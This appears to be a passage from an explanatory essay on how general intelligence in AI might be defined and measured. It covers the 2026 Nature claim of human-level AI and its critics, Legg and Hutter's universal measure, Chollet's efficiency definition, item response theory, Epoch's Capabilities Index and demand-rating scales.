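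Critics who think new long-term learning is part of intelligence can dispute the first premise, because the IQ test that Molaison took requires very little of it and so left out the ability he had lost. Most people would still call Molaison intelligent after talking to him, but that judgment relies on an ordinary sense of the word, not on a measurement.

The second premise has to state exactly which ability is missing. Molaison had formed memories normally until his operation, and the three men with aphasia had used language for most of their lives. Their cases show that an adult can stay intelligent after losing an ability, but a child might still need that ability to become intelligent. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues described three young people whose amnesia began in childhood, in one case at birth. They could barely remember the events of their daily lives, yet they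 attended ordinary schools and had average or slightly below-average knowledge and language skills. This is better evidence that a person can develop intelligence without remembering events. But these children had clearly learned many facts, so their cases don't show that a person can develop intelligence without storing anything.

An ability can be good evidence of general intelligence without being necessary for it, so lacking it can still count against a system. Suppose that 95% of generally intelligent systems have the ability and only 20% of other systems do. Someone who thinks a system has a 50% chance of being generally intelligent should lower that estimate to about 6% after learning that it lacks the ability. (The odds fall from 1:1 to 0.05:0.80, or 1:16.) These numbers are invented, and the real ones may differ greatly between people and machines.

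An example of someone who is intelligent without one ability also doesn't show that a person could be intelligent without several at once. A plane may be able to fly without any one of its four engines, but that doesn't mean it can fly without all four. Molaison could still speak, and the men with aphasia could still remember. Showing that a system can be generally intelligent while lacking a body, lasting memory and goals of its own would require an intelligent person who lacked all three, or a different argument.

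*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that odd errors do not by themselves show that an AI system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that a high IQ score cannot show that it has broad abilities beyond such tests. Judging a system's general intelligence therefore requires looking at the overall pattern of what it can and can't do.

### The case in *Nature*

In February 2026 *Nature* published the most prominent argument yet that AI has already reached the human standard, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). The four researchers, from philosophy, computer science and linguistics, start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They rely heavily on the fact that no single person can do everything either.

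They say children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence, but at different levels and with different strengths. Their standard requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and more than superficial ability in each. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field or a human way of thinking.

Chen and colleagues divide the evidence into three tiers, as Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that few people reach the third.

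They then answer a series of objections, often by pointing to someone who has the same limitation:

| Objection to language models | Comparison |
|---|---|
| They have no body | Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| They make things up | People, who have false memories and state them confidently |
| They need too many examples to learn | A chess master who took ten years to reach a level that someone else reached in one |
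| They don't set their own goals | The Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers correctly but only when asked |

The comparison with Hawking shows that intelligence doesn't require much movement. But as Will Conner objects on Daily Nous, Hawking was still an embodied person who pursued his own goals. He could also see and hear, and he became ill only as an adult. His case is weak evidence about a system that has never had a body.

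The chess example depends on treating intelligence as a level of skill. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently one acquires skills, so by his definition the master who needed one year showed more intelligence than the one who needed ten. Chen and colleagues can reject that definition, but the chess example gives no reason to reject it.

Pointing out that people also make mistakes is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect accuracy from models, but not to a critic who says that models make different mistakes from people. One reader of Daily Nous notes that a philosophy professor can usually say which questions he is likely to get wrong, and believes that models cannot. Researchers can test whether models have this ability.

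Another problem with the table is that each comparison removes one requirement, while a language model may lack several at once. Hawking could set goals, the chess master had a body, and the Oracle is imaginary. Chen and colleagues also argue, independently of the table, that the models' successes are evidence too, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much less. Whether this is enough depends on how far a model's successes can count in the same way as a person's.

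### The published replies

Several critics think that Chen and colleagues changed the standard partway through their argument. The philosopher Daniel Story notes on Daily Nous that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, which includes things that involve moving, but then call it anthropocentric to require a body. Chen and colleagues could reply that movement isn't a cognitive task, but they would then have to say which tasks are cognitive, and they chose not to give a strict definition. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related complaint, that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms were interchangeable.

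A commenter on Leiter Reports complains that the bar is set low when convenient, because a model is excused from matching specialists in every field on the grounds that no human could, even though it has far more data, memory and energy than any human. The commenter suggests comparing a machine with a person who uses the same energy and space. That would be a useful measure of efficiency but an odd definition of intelligence, because a model would count as more intelligent whenever someone built a more efficient chip.

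*Nature* also published a short reply by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that success on benchmarks is not enough to show it. This differs from the claim that AGI always meant something superhuman. Most people are flexible in unfamiliar situations, so the definition need not exclude them.

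Their best evidence comes from an experiment on judging how reliable news sources are. Language models often gave the same ratings as people but relied on different criteria. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. The different criteria alone would not prove anything, because a good judge need not think like a person, but confidence without evidence is a fault in any judge.

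Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and evidence that few companies have seen a substantial return on it. But companies take time to reorganise their work around a new technology, and Chen and colleagues deny that intelligence has to be profitable. A newer result has also weakened the argument about novelty. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do, which is direct evidence of flexibility, though only in small closed worlds.

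In *AI and the human mind* (*Nature*, 2026), Alfredo Vannacci objects to treating people and language models as two black boxes and judging both by their output. He argues that intelligence is the only explanation we have for people's intelligent behaviour, whereas token prediction by statistical optimisation is enough to explain what the models do. To establish AGI, he would require behaviour that this known mechanism cannot fully explain.

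Strangely, people would no longer meet this standard if neuroscientists one day explained human thought completely in terms of neurons. Token prediction also describes what a model's training rewards, but not what the model learned to do. Nanda's small network was trained to answer sums correctly, and knowing this would not have revealed that it used rotations around a circle. Leon Bergen, one of the four researchers, told Johnson that we lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

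The philosopher Tim Maudlin has a better argument for treating people and machines differently. He imagines a table so large that it lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. A machine that looked up its replies in the table would pass any typed test without being intelligent, so intelligence must be more than giving the right output. Maudlin's point is about what "intelligence" means, so it doesn't matter that the table would not fit in the visible universe.

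He adds that knowing where an answer came from is legitimate evidence. A shopper can recognise a real apple at a quick look, but that would not be enough if the shopper knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing fakes. Similarly, we can infer intelligence from a person's conversation because we already know a lot about people, but a machine built to produce human-like text needs closer examination.

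Maudlin is right about this, which is why Chen and colleagues can't simply demand equal evidence for people and models. A driving test can be short because the examiner knows that the candidate has human eyes and reflexes. But the argument is a reason to do more testing, not to refuse forever to accept the results. No real model is a table of all conversations, and tests on new problems can rule out many simpler ways of faking an ability. Maudlin himself would not accept output alone as proof, however good, and would presumably want to know how the machine produced it.

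Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that a mind is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism will not be persuaded by any number of successful tests, whichever people are chosen as the human baseline.

### Politics in the definition

Some critics say that no definition of AGI is politically neutral. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart classify existing definitions and argue that they rest on incompatible values and assumptions. A definition based on economically valuable work, for example, gives weight to what employers pay for. Caring for a relative takes patience and good judgement, but counts for little under such a definition because it is usually unpaid.

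The choice between a loose and a strict definition can also serve someone's interests. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that looser definitions spread as the commercial incentives to claim AGI grew. Lenthall-Cleary worries that very strict ones let people ignore how capable current systems have become. Both points are reasons for developers not to be the only ones who choose the definition, though neither shows that a particular definition is wrong.

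Earlier intelligence tests show what can happen to people a standard excludes. In the 1910s the American psychologist Henry Goddard had his assistants test immigrants at Ellis Island, in New York, and classified about four-fifths of the Jewish, Hungarian, Italian and Russian adults in his sample as "feeble-minded". Many had just crossed the Atlantic in the cheapest class, had little schooling, and answered through an interpreter. Goddard considered his test a scientific measurement, but few people would now accept the result.

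A definition of AGI can imply that people who fall below its line are less than fully intelligent, especially when the line is called "human-level", even though its designers usually don't intend to rank people. Google DeepMind's plan for comparing AI with people uses only adults who have completed secondary school. That is a sensible group for comparing a system with educated workers, but calling their results "human performance" would leave out hundreds of millions of adults.

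Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want a wider range of people to help decide what machine intelligence should be. Autistic people could point out where a test confuses language with reasoning, as Dawson, who is autistic, has done. Wider participation can help settle which abilities are worth testing and which groups a baseline should include, but experiments are still needed to find out whether a test measures those abilities in people or in machines.

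## Definitions and difficulty scales that do not start from people

Any human baseline depends on which people researchers choose, so some researchers have tried to do without one. They have proposed mathematical definitions of intelligence, tests for any kind of system, and ways to rate a task's difficulty without counting how many people can do it.

### Success in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2006) proposed the best-known definition of this kind in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. They looked for what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common and settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Although they started from human intelligence, they then defined the measure mathematically without any reference to people.

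An agent is anything that acts, and its environment is whatever responds to it. On each turn the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well it is doing, and the agent replies with an action. In a chess environment, for example, the observation could be the position on the board, and the agent could get a reward for winning. The agent doesn't know the rules in advance and has to work out what earns rewards. The total reward from any environment is at most 1.

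Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally, and simpler ones count for more. The intelligence of an agent *π* is

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over all environments *μ*, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in each. *K*(*μ*), known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight. A trillion zeros in a row have a low complexity, because a short program can print them with a loop. A trillion random digits have a very high one, because hardly any program can produce them without listing them.

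The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests already rely on it. When a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces the first four numbers and then gives 58.

A longer account of the measure, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), explains why intelligence can differ from success. In its example, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, and you keep the note whenever you say yes. By the thirteenth note, "yes" is the intelligent answer, even if the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent person who had missed the pattern might say no and survive. The measure weights environments so that, on average, it rewards the choice that ought to work.

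*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. There is a good case for this objection, because the razor helps an agent choose between explanations of its environment, whereas the formula uses it to set how much each environment counts. Describing a hospital would take a very long program, so an agent that could run a hospital well would get almost no credit for it.

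The measure sensibly ranks Deep Blue very low, because chess is only one environment and the chess machine would fail in nearly all the others. A crude program that records which actions brought rewards after each observation would score higher, because many environments have some pattern that it can exploit. AIXI, an ideal agent, would score highest, but nobody can build it because it would have to do impossible calculations. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank, but they suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

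*Universal Intelligence* counts a problem as difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. This differs from complexity in the formula, since an extremely complicated environment can still give the full reward whatever the agent does.

### How the choice of language can reverse a ranking

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Suppose, unrealistically, that there are only two environments, and their shortest descriptions are 3 and 5 bits long. The environments then have weights of 2⁻³ = 0.125 and 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125.

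| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the first environment | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Reward in the second environment | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Score if the descriptions take 3 and 5 bits | **0.116** | 0.081 |
| Score if the descriptions take 5 and 3 bits | 0.041 | **0.138** |

In the first language, A's score is 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.03125 = 0.116, which is higher than B's because A does well in the simpler environment. A second language describes the other environment more briefly, which swaps the two lengths. B now looks more than three times as intelligent as A, although neither agent has changed.

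A theorem limits this effect. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing languages lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator. But this limit can be very loose. A 2-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 4, and a 100-bit translator would allow a factor of about 10³⁰.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a language like Lisp, which is built around lists, would favour agents that are good with lists, while one like Prolog would favour agents that are good with logical rules. They also consider a language that resembles the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. That would make the scores more relevant to ordinary problems, but someone would have to decide which features of the world to include. Because there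 is no standard language, the measure still depends on which one people choose.

### Approximating a measure nobody can compute

Nobody can calculate *K* in general. Suppose someone finds a 20-bit program that describes an environment. To show that it is the shortest, they would have to run every shorter program and check what it does. Some of those programs never stop, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. A program still running after a year might yet produce the right description, or it might run forever.

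*Universal Intelligence* argues that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test, and compares intelligence with randomness. Nobody can check a sequence of digits for every possible pattern, but if randomness just meant passing a fixed list of tests, someone could design a regular sequence that passed them all. The paper therefore favours keeping the strict definition and looking for better tests. This defence is reasonable, but it means any actual score comes from an approximation.

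One approximation counts running time as well as length, so a short program that takes a very long time to run no longer counts as simple. The C-Test, a set of letter sequences to continue, grades its questions with a complexity measure of this kind. The questions look like ordinary IQ questions, but their difficulty is calculated rather than based on how many people got them right. However, the calculation takes a lot of computing. Legg and Veness report that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs.

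Legg and Veness avoided calculating complexity by generating environments at random. They picked a program's symbols one at a time until it ended, then let the agent interact with the program. Each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so simple environments count for more. Their programming language had eight basic symbols, and they discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a turn, since it might never stop. They ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

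Legg and Veness tested a random agent and several learning programs, most of them on 10,000 sampled environments. In runs of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked as expected, from the random agent at the bottom to a simplified version of AIXI at the top. The simplified AIXI ranked lower in shorter runs, apparently because its detailed model of the world takes longer to learn. Small changes to the language made little difference, but they tried only one language, so they could not show that the ranking would hold for a very different one.

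The researchers' main evidence that the test works is that agents they already considered more intelligent scored higher. The test uses no human scores, but its validation still depends on human judgement.

### Chollet's defence of a human scope

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a test of intelligence must specify its scope, the range of tasks it covers. He starts from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which all learning methods do equally well on average across every possible problem. Suppose a learner has seen 0, 0, 0 and must guess whether the next digit is 0 or 1. Half of all possible sequences that start this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so a learner that expects the pattern to continue and one that expects it to break are each right half the time.

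Real learners do better than chance because they make assumptions that suit the problems they meet. But the theorem doesn't refute Legg and Hutter, because it weights all problems equally, while their weighting favours learners that expect patterns to continue. Chollet himself notes that the tasks that matter in our universe are not spread evenly across all possible problems.

He argues more broadly that human intelligence is specialised too, and compares it with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so one could measure a general factor of fitness. Human bodies can also do things that evolution never prepared them for, such as climbing Everest. But no amount of fitness would help anyone on the surface of Venus or in most of the rest of the universe.

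The mind has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, which is close to ordinary navigation. When researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a very simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. People also solve puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four.

Chollet concludes that a human frame of reference is legitimate and even necessary. He claims that human-relevant tasks are, for now, the only ones researchers can meaningfully assess, but he doesn't deny that very different kinds of intelligence could exist or have value.

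The argument that a test needs a scope is stronger than the argument that the scope must be human. Researchers can check answers to some tasks that no person can do. For example, when software predicts a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, they can check the prediction against the patient's records. A scope could therefore extend beyond human abilities, as long as people could check the results and cared about the tasks. Chollet accepts that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective".

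### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills within a chosen scope. He objects to measuring skill alone because developers can raise it without making the system learn more efficiently. They can build in the solution, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or supply enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, beat top players after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. Within days of the public being able to play against it, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

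Chollet separates the learner from the program it produces for a task. An engineer who writes a chess program shows intelligence, but the finished program may have none. In simplified form, his measure is the average over all tasks in the scope of

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Value is how much the tester cares about the task, and skill is the level the system has to reach. Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system had at the start. Experience is the useful new information the system receives while learning, so repeating lessons it has already absorbed doesn't count against it. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test differs from what worked in training. It is zero if the simplest program that did well in training also does well enough in the test.

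Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task. The task's generalisation difficulty is 0.8, and value and skill both equal 1. Each system starts with prior knowledge of 0.2, but one needs 0.2 units of experience and the other needs 0.6. The faster learner scores 0.8/(0.2 + 0.2) = 2 and the slower one scores 0.8/(0.2 + 0.6) = 1. A test that measured only final skill would give them the same score.

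The full formula measures information by the length of the shortest program, so it has the same problems as Legg and Hutter's. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) shows how badly the choice of language can affect it. Generalisation difficulty is a ratio of two lengths. If the lengths are 1 and 100 bits in one language, the ratio is 0.01. In another language, where every description is a million bits longer, the ratio is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. The same task then rates as needing almost as much generalisation as the scale allows, instead of almost none. Even if the language were fixed in advance, the lengths would be impossible to compute, or even to approximate to within a fixed error.

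Gurevich doesn't think this ruins the approach, because the mathematics serves mainly as inspiration. Chollet's practical advice is to choose systems with similar prior knowledge, give them unfamiliar tasks from a shared scope, and compare how much experience each needs to reach the same level of skill. ARC-AGI follows much of this advice, which doesn't require calculating a shortest program.

Gurevich reports a more basic doubt from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asks which real-world phenomenon Chollet's precise model describes. People use the word "intelligence" for many things, including what IQ tests measure, and a model of efficient learning captures only some of them. Chollet can accept this, since he presents his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only correct one.

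### Whether people are general

Yampolskiy also thinks that humans are specialised, but he concludes that matching human abilities is not enough for AGI. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Humans are therefore not general if there is even one task that some agent could learn and no human could.

Yann LeCun imagines a surgeon cutting the roughly one million fibres in a baby's optic nerve and inserting a device that reconnects them in a random but fixed order. All the information still reaches the brain, but signals from neighbouring points in the scene now go to unrelated places. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people do, because the visual part of the brain relies on neighbouring signals coming from neighbouring points in the scene. A learning program with no built-in assumption about which signals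 are neighbours would do equally well with the original order or the scrambled one.

Nobody has done this experiment, so LeCun's confidence is based on what is known about the brain's wiring. The conclusion is still plausible, and Yampolskiy gives examples of things software has already done that people probably couldn't learn to do, such as recovering passwords from the sound of typing.

The argument shows that people are not general in Yampolskiy's sense, but his sense is extremely strict. If two systems could each learn a task that the other could not, neither would be general. His definition resembles the demand that an AGI do anything a human can do, but it extends the list of tasks to everything any possible agent could learn. As Yampolskiy acknowledges, it also makes AGI the same as superintelligence. That leaves no word for a system that is merely very versatile.

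LeCun returned to the subject in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The paper questions whether Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess, since he is far better than other people but an ordinary computer can easily beat him. It argues that people consider their own intelligence general only because they can't perceive what they are unable to do.

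Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to this view in December 2025. They said it confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

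Both sides have a point. Hassabis and Musk are right in principle, because a person with a pencil and plenty of paper can follow the steps of any program. In practice, a billion steps would take that person about 32 years at one step a second without sleep, while a computer can do them in seconds. But nearly all the problems that people can't handle are of no interest to anyone. A million on-or-off signals can form 2^1,000,000 patterns, and almost every way of sorting those patterns into two groups is arbitrary, so failing to learn one is not much of a limitation. LeCun's example is more persuasive than such counts because seeing is useful.

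Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They reject Chollet's advice to measure progress against people, although their own definition uses human performance as the level to beat.

They also say that Legg and Hutter's definition sets an impossible goal, because an agent with finite resources can't do well at infinitely many tasks. But they overlook the weights that the definition gives to environments. These add up to no more than 1, so some finite set of environments must carry nearly all the weight, and an agent could in principle get close to the top score by mastering only those.

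Goldfeder and colleagues include the word "useful" to rule out an endless supply of pointless tasks, but they leave it to others to say what makes a task useful. They mention economic value and social agreement as possibilities. The speed of learning can't be measured until someone has chosen the tasks, and both suggestions leave that choice to people.

### One task, many interfaces

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has spent much of his career on tests for any kind of system. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, describe how such a test could work for people, animals, machines and groups. The task stays the same for all test-takers, but the interface, meaning how they receive information and respond, changes to suit each one.

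They give the example of Kate Allatt, whose doctors thought she was in a vegetative state. She was conscious but almost completely paralysed, which people discovered only when she spelled out words by blinking. She would have scored zero on a spoken test because of its interface, not because she lacked intelligence.

A fair interface should neither add information about the task nor hide any. One way to make this precise is to require that every signal in one version correspond to exactly one signal in the other. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warn that this may not be enough, because decoding the signals can take effort. LeCun's scrambled optic nerve, for example, hides nothing, since each fibre still carries its signal to exactly one place, but it would make seeing far harder. Coloured grids pose a milder form of the same problem, because people see them as pictures while language models receive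 them as rows of numbers.

In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed an adaptive test that starts with very simple environments and makes them more complex and faster as long as the taker does well. The tester can stop it at any time, but a longer test gives a more accurate result. The score reflects how complex and fast the environments can become before the taker fails, so the test doesn't have to average over infinitely many of them.

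Researchers later built a simplified prototype and gave the same exercises to people and to standard learning programs, through different interfaces. People did not clearly outperform the programs, and according to Legg and Veness, they did no better than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the prototype could be applied to any system but did not measure intelligence properly. It did not adapt to the test-taker as the original design did, and its environments were limited and contained only simple patterns. These are good reasons, but they explain a result that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo already thought was wrong. If a test must rank people above a simple program that keeps a table of past rewards before anyone will trust it, then people still fix a point on the scale, much as melting ice does for a thermometer. That is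 probably unavoidable at the start, since a measure that ranked people level with such a program would have little to do with what anyone means by intelligence.

### Difficulty estimated from results

Researchers can also scale difficulty without defining intelligence at all. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In a common version, the chance of a right answer is

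*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* (theta) is the taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is one half. The slope *a* shows how sharply the question separates stronger takers from weaker ones. With *a* = 1.5, the formula gives these chances:

| Ability of the taker | Question with difficulty 0 | Question with difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
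| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 82% | 18% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% |

Nobody observes ability or difficulty directly, so a computer searches for the values of both that make the actual pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. The test takers can all be AI models, so the method needs no human results.

METR's time-horizon curve is a special case of this formula. METR sets each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time a skilled person needs, and estimates only the model's ability and the slope. Item response theory also estimates the difficulty, so a task that takes a person ten hours can turn out to be easy for a model.

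Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, and each model gets one ability score. Models that never took the same test can then be compared, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take.

Suppose every slope is 1. On an old benchmark, model X scores 50% and model Y scores 88%, which puts Y about 2 units above X. On a newer and harder benchmark, Y scores 27% and model Z scores 73%, which puts Z about 2 units above Y. Z is therefore about 4 units above X, and the formula predicts that it would score about 98% on the old benchmark. A simple average of published scores would give X 50%, Y 57.5% and Z 73%, putting X only just behind Y.

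The scale's zero and unit are conventions. For example, adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any of the predictions. Epoch fixes its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean 15% more ability than a score of 130, and it is unrelated to an IQ of 150.

The method can also help find faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, stronger models may fail the question as often as weaker ones, or more often, making the slope close to zero or negative. The benchmark's makers can then check the answer. Humanity's Last Exam could have used this method alongside its expert review, which let some wrong answers through.

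A question's difficulty, when estimated from models' results, depends on which models were tested, just as a chess rating depends on which players took part. If all the models are bad at interpreting images, questions about pictures will look hard, and they may look much easier once developers fix that weakness. The single ability score also hides differences in models' strengths, since two models can have the same score even though one is better at programming and the other at reading charts.

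Epoch's estimates of difficulty do not depend on human success rates, but people still choose the benchmarks. Epoch can only combine tests that someone thought worth building, many of which cover mathematics, programming and science. A model that improved greatly at something no benchmark covers would not move up the index.

### Ratings of what a task demands

Item response theory can't give the difficulty of a question that no model has tried, and it doesn't explain why a question is hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) try to solve both problems by rating what each question requires.

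Researchers wrote 18 rating scales that start at 0 for no demand and rise to 5 or more. Some scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and working out what others think. Others cover areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences, or features of the question such as how unusual it is. A question about a rare drug interaction might get a 5 for scientific knowledge but a 1 for logical reasoning. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to rate about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks on these scales.

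The ratings show what a benchmark really tests. Microsoft Research's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* (2025) describes a benchmark of civil service exam questions that was supposed to test logical reasoning. The questions also required specialised knowledge, so a model could fail them without being bad at logic.

The researchers then gave 15 language models the questions and plotted each model's success against the level of each demand. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, much as its time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Each model gets a profile of separate abilities, like the one behind Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI Score, but based on the difficulty it can handle instead of points added up over a list of tasks.

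The researchers trained a program to estimate a model's chance of success on new questions from the 18 ratings alone. Microsoft Research reports an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. If a hypothetical model answered 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. An accuracy of 88% would remove two-fifths of the remaining errors, which is useful but much less impressive than it sounds.

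A better sign comes from Zhou and colleagues' comparison of the demand ratings with predictors that worked from the text of the questions, including a language model trained for the purpose. The ratings had their clearest advantage on tasks and benchmarks that the predictors had not seen in training. This case matters most in practice, because an employer usually wants to know how a model will do on work that no benchmark covers. The advantage also suggests that the scales capture something about the tasks, and not just quirks of particular benchmarks.

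The scales don't assume that a task is hard for a model because it is hard for people. The prediction program learns from the models' results how much each demand matters, so a high rating for knowledge could turn out to hardly lower a model's chances of success. But people chose the 18 demands and wrote the descriptions of each level, and the levels of knowledge correspond roughly to stages of schooling. GPT-4o, which applied the descriptions, had learned from human writing. If a task is hard for machines for a reason that people have no word for, none of the 18 ratings will measure that reason directly. The predictions would then fail in a consistent way, and researchers could use those failures to find a missing scale.

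A later proposal, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, would bring people back into the scale by tying each level to the share of the world's population that could succeed at it. This would make the levels easier to understand, and using the whole world would avoid treating a few educated volunteers as the human standard. But nobody has tested a representative sample of the world on such tasks, so researchers would have to estimate the shares from the groups they have tested.
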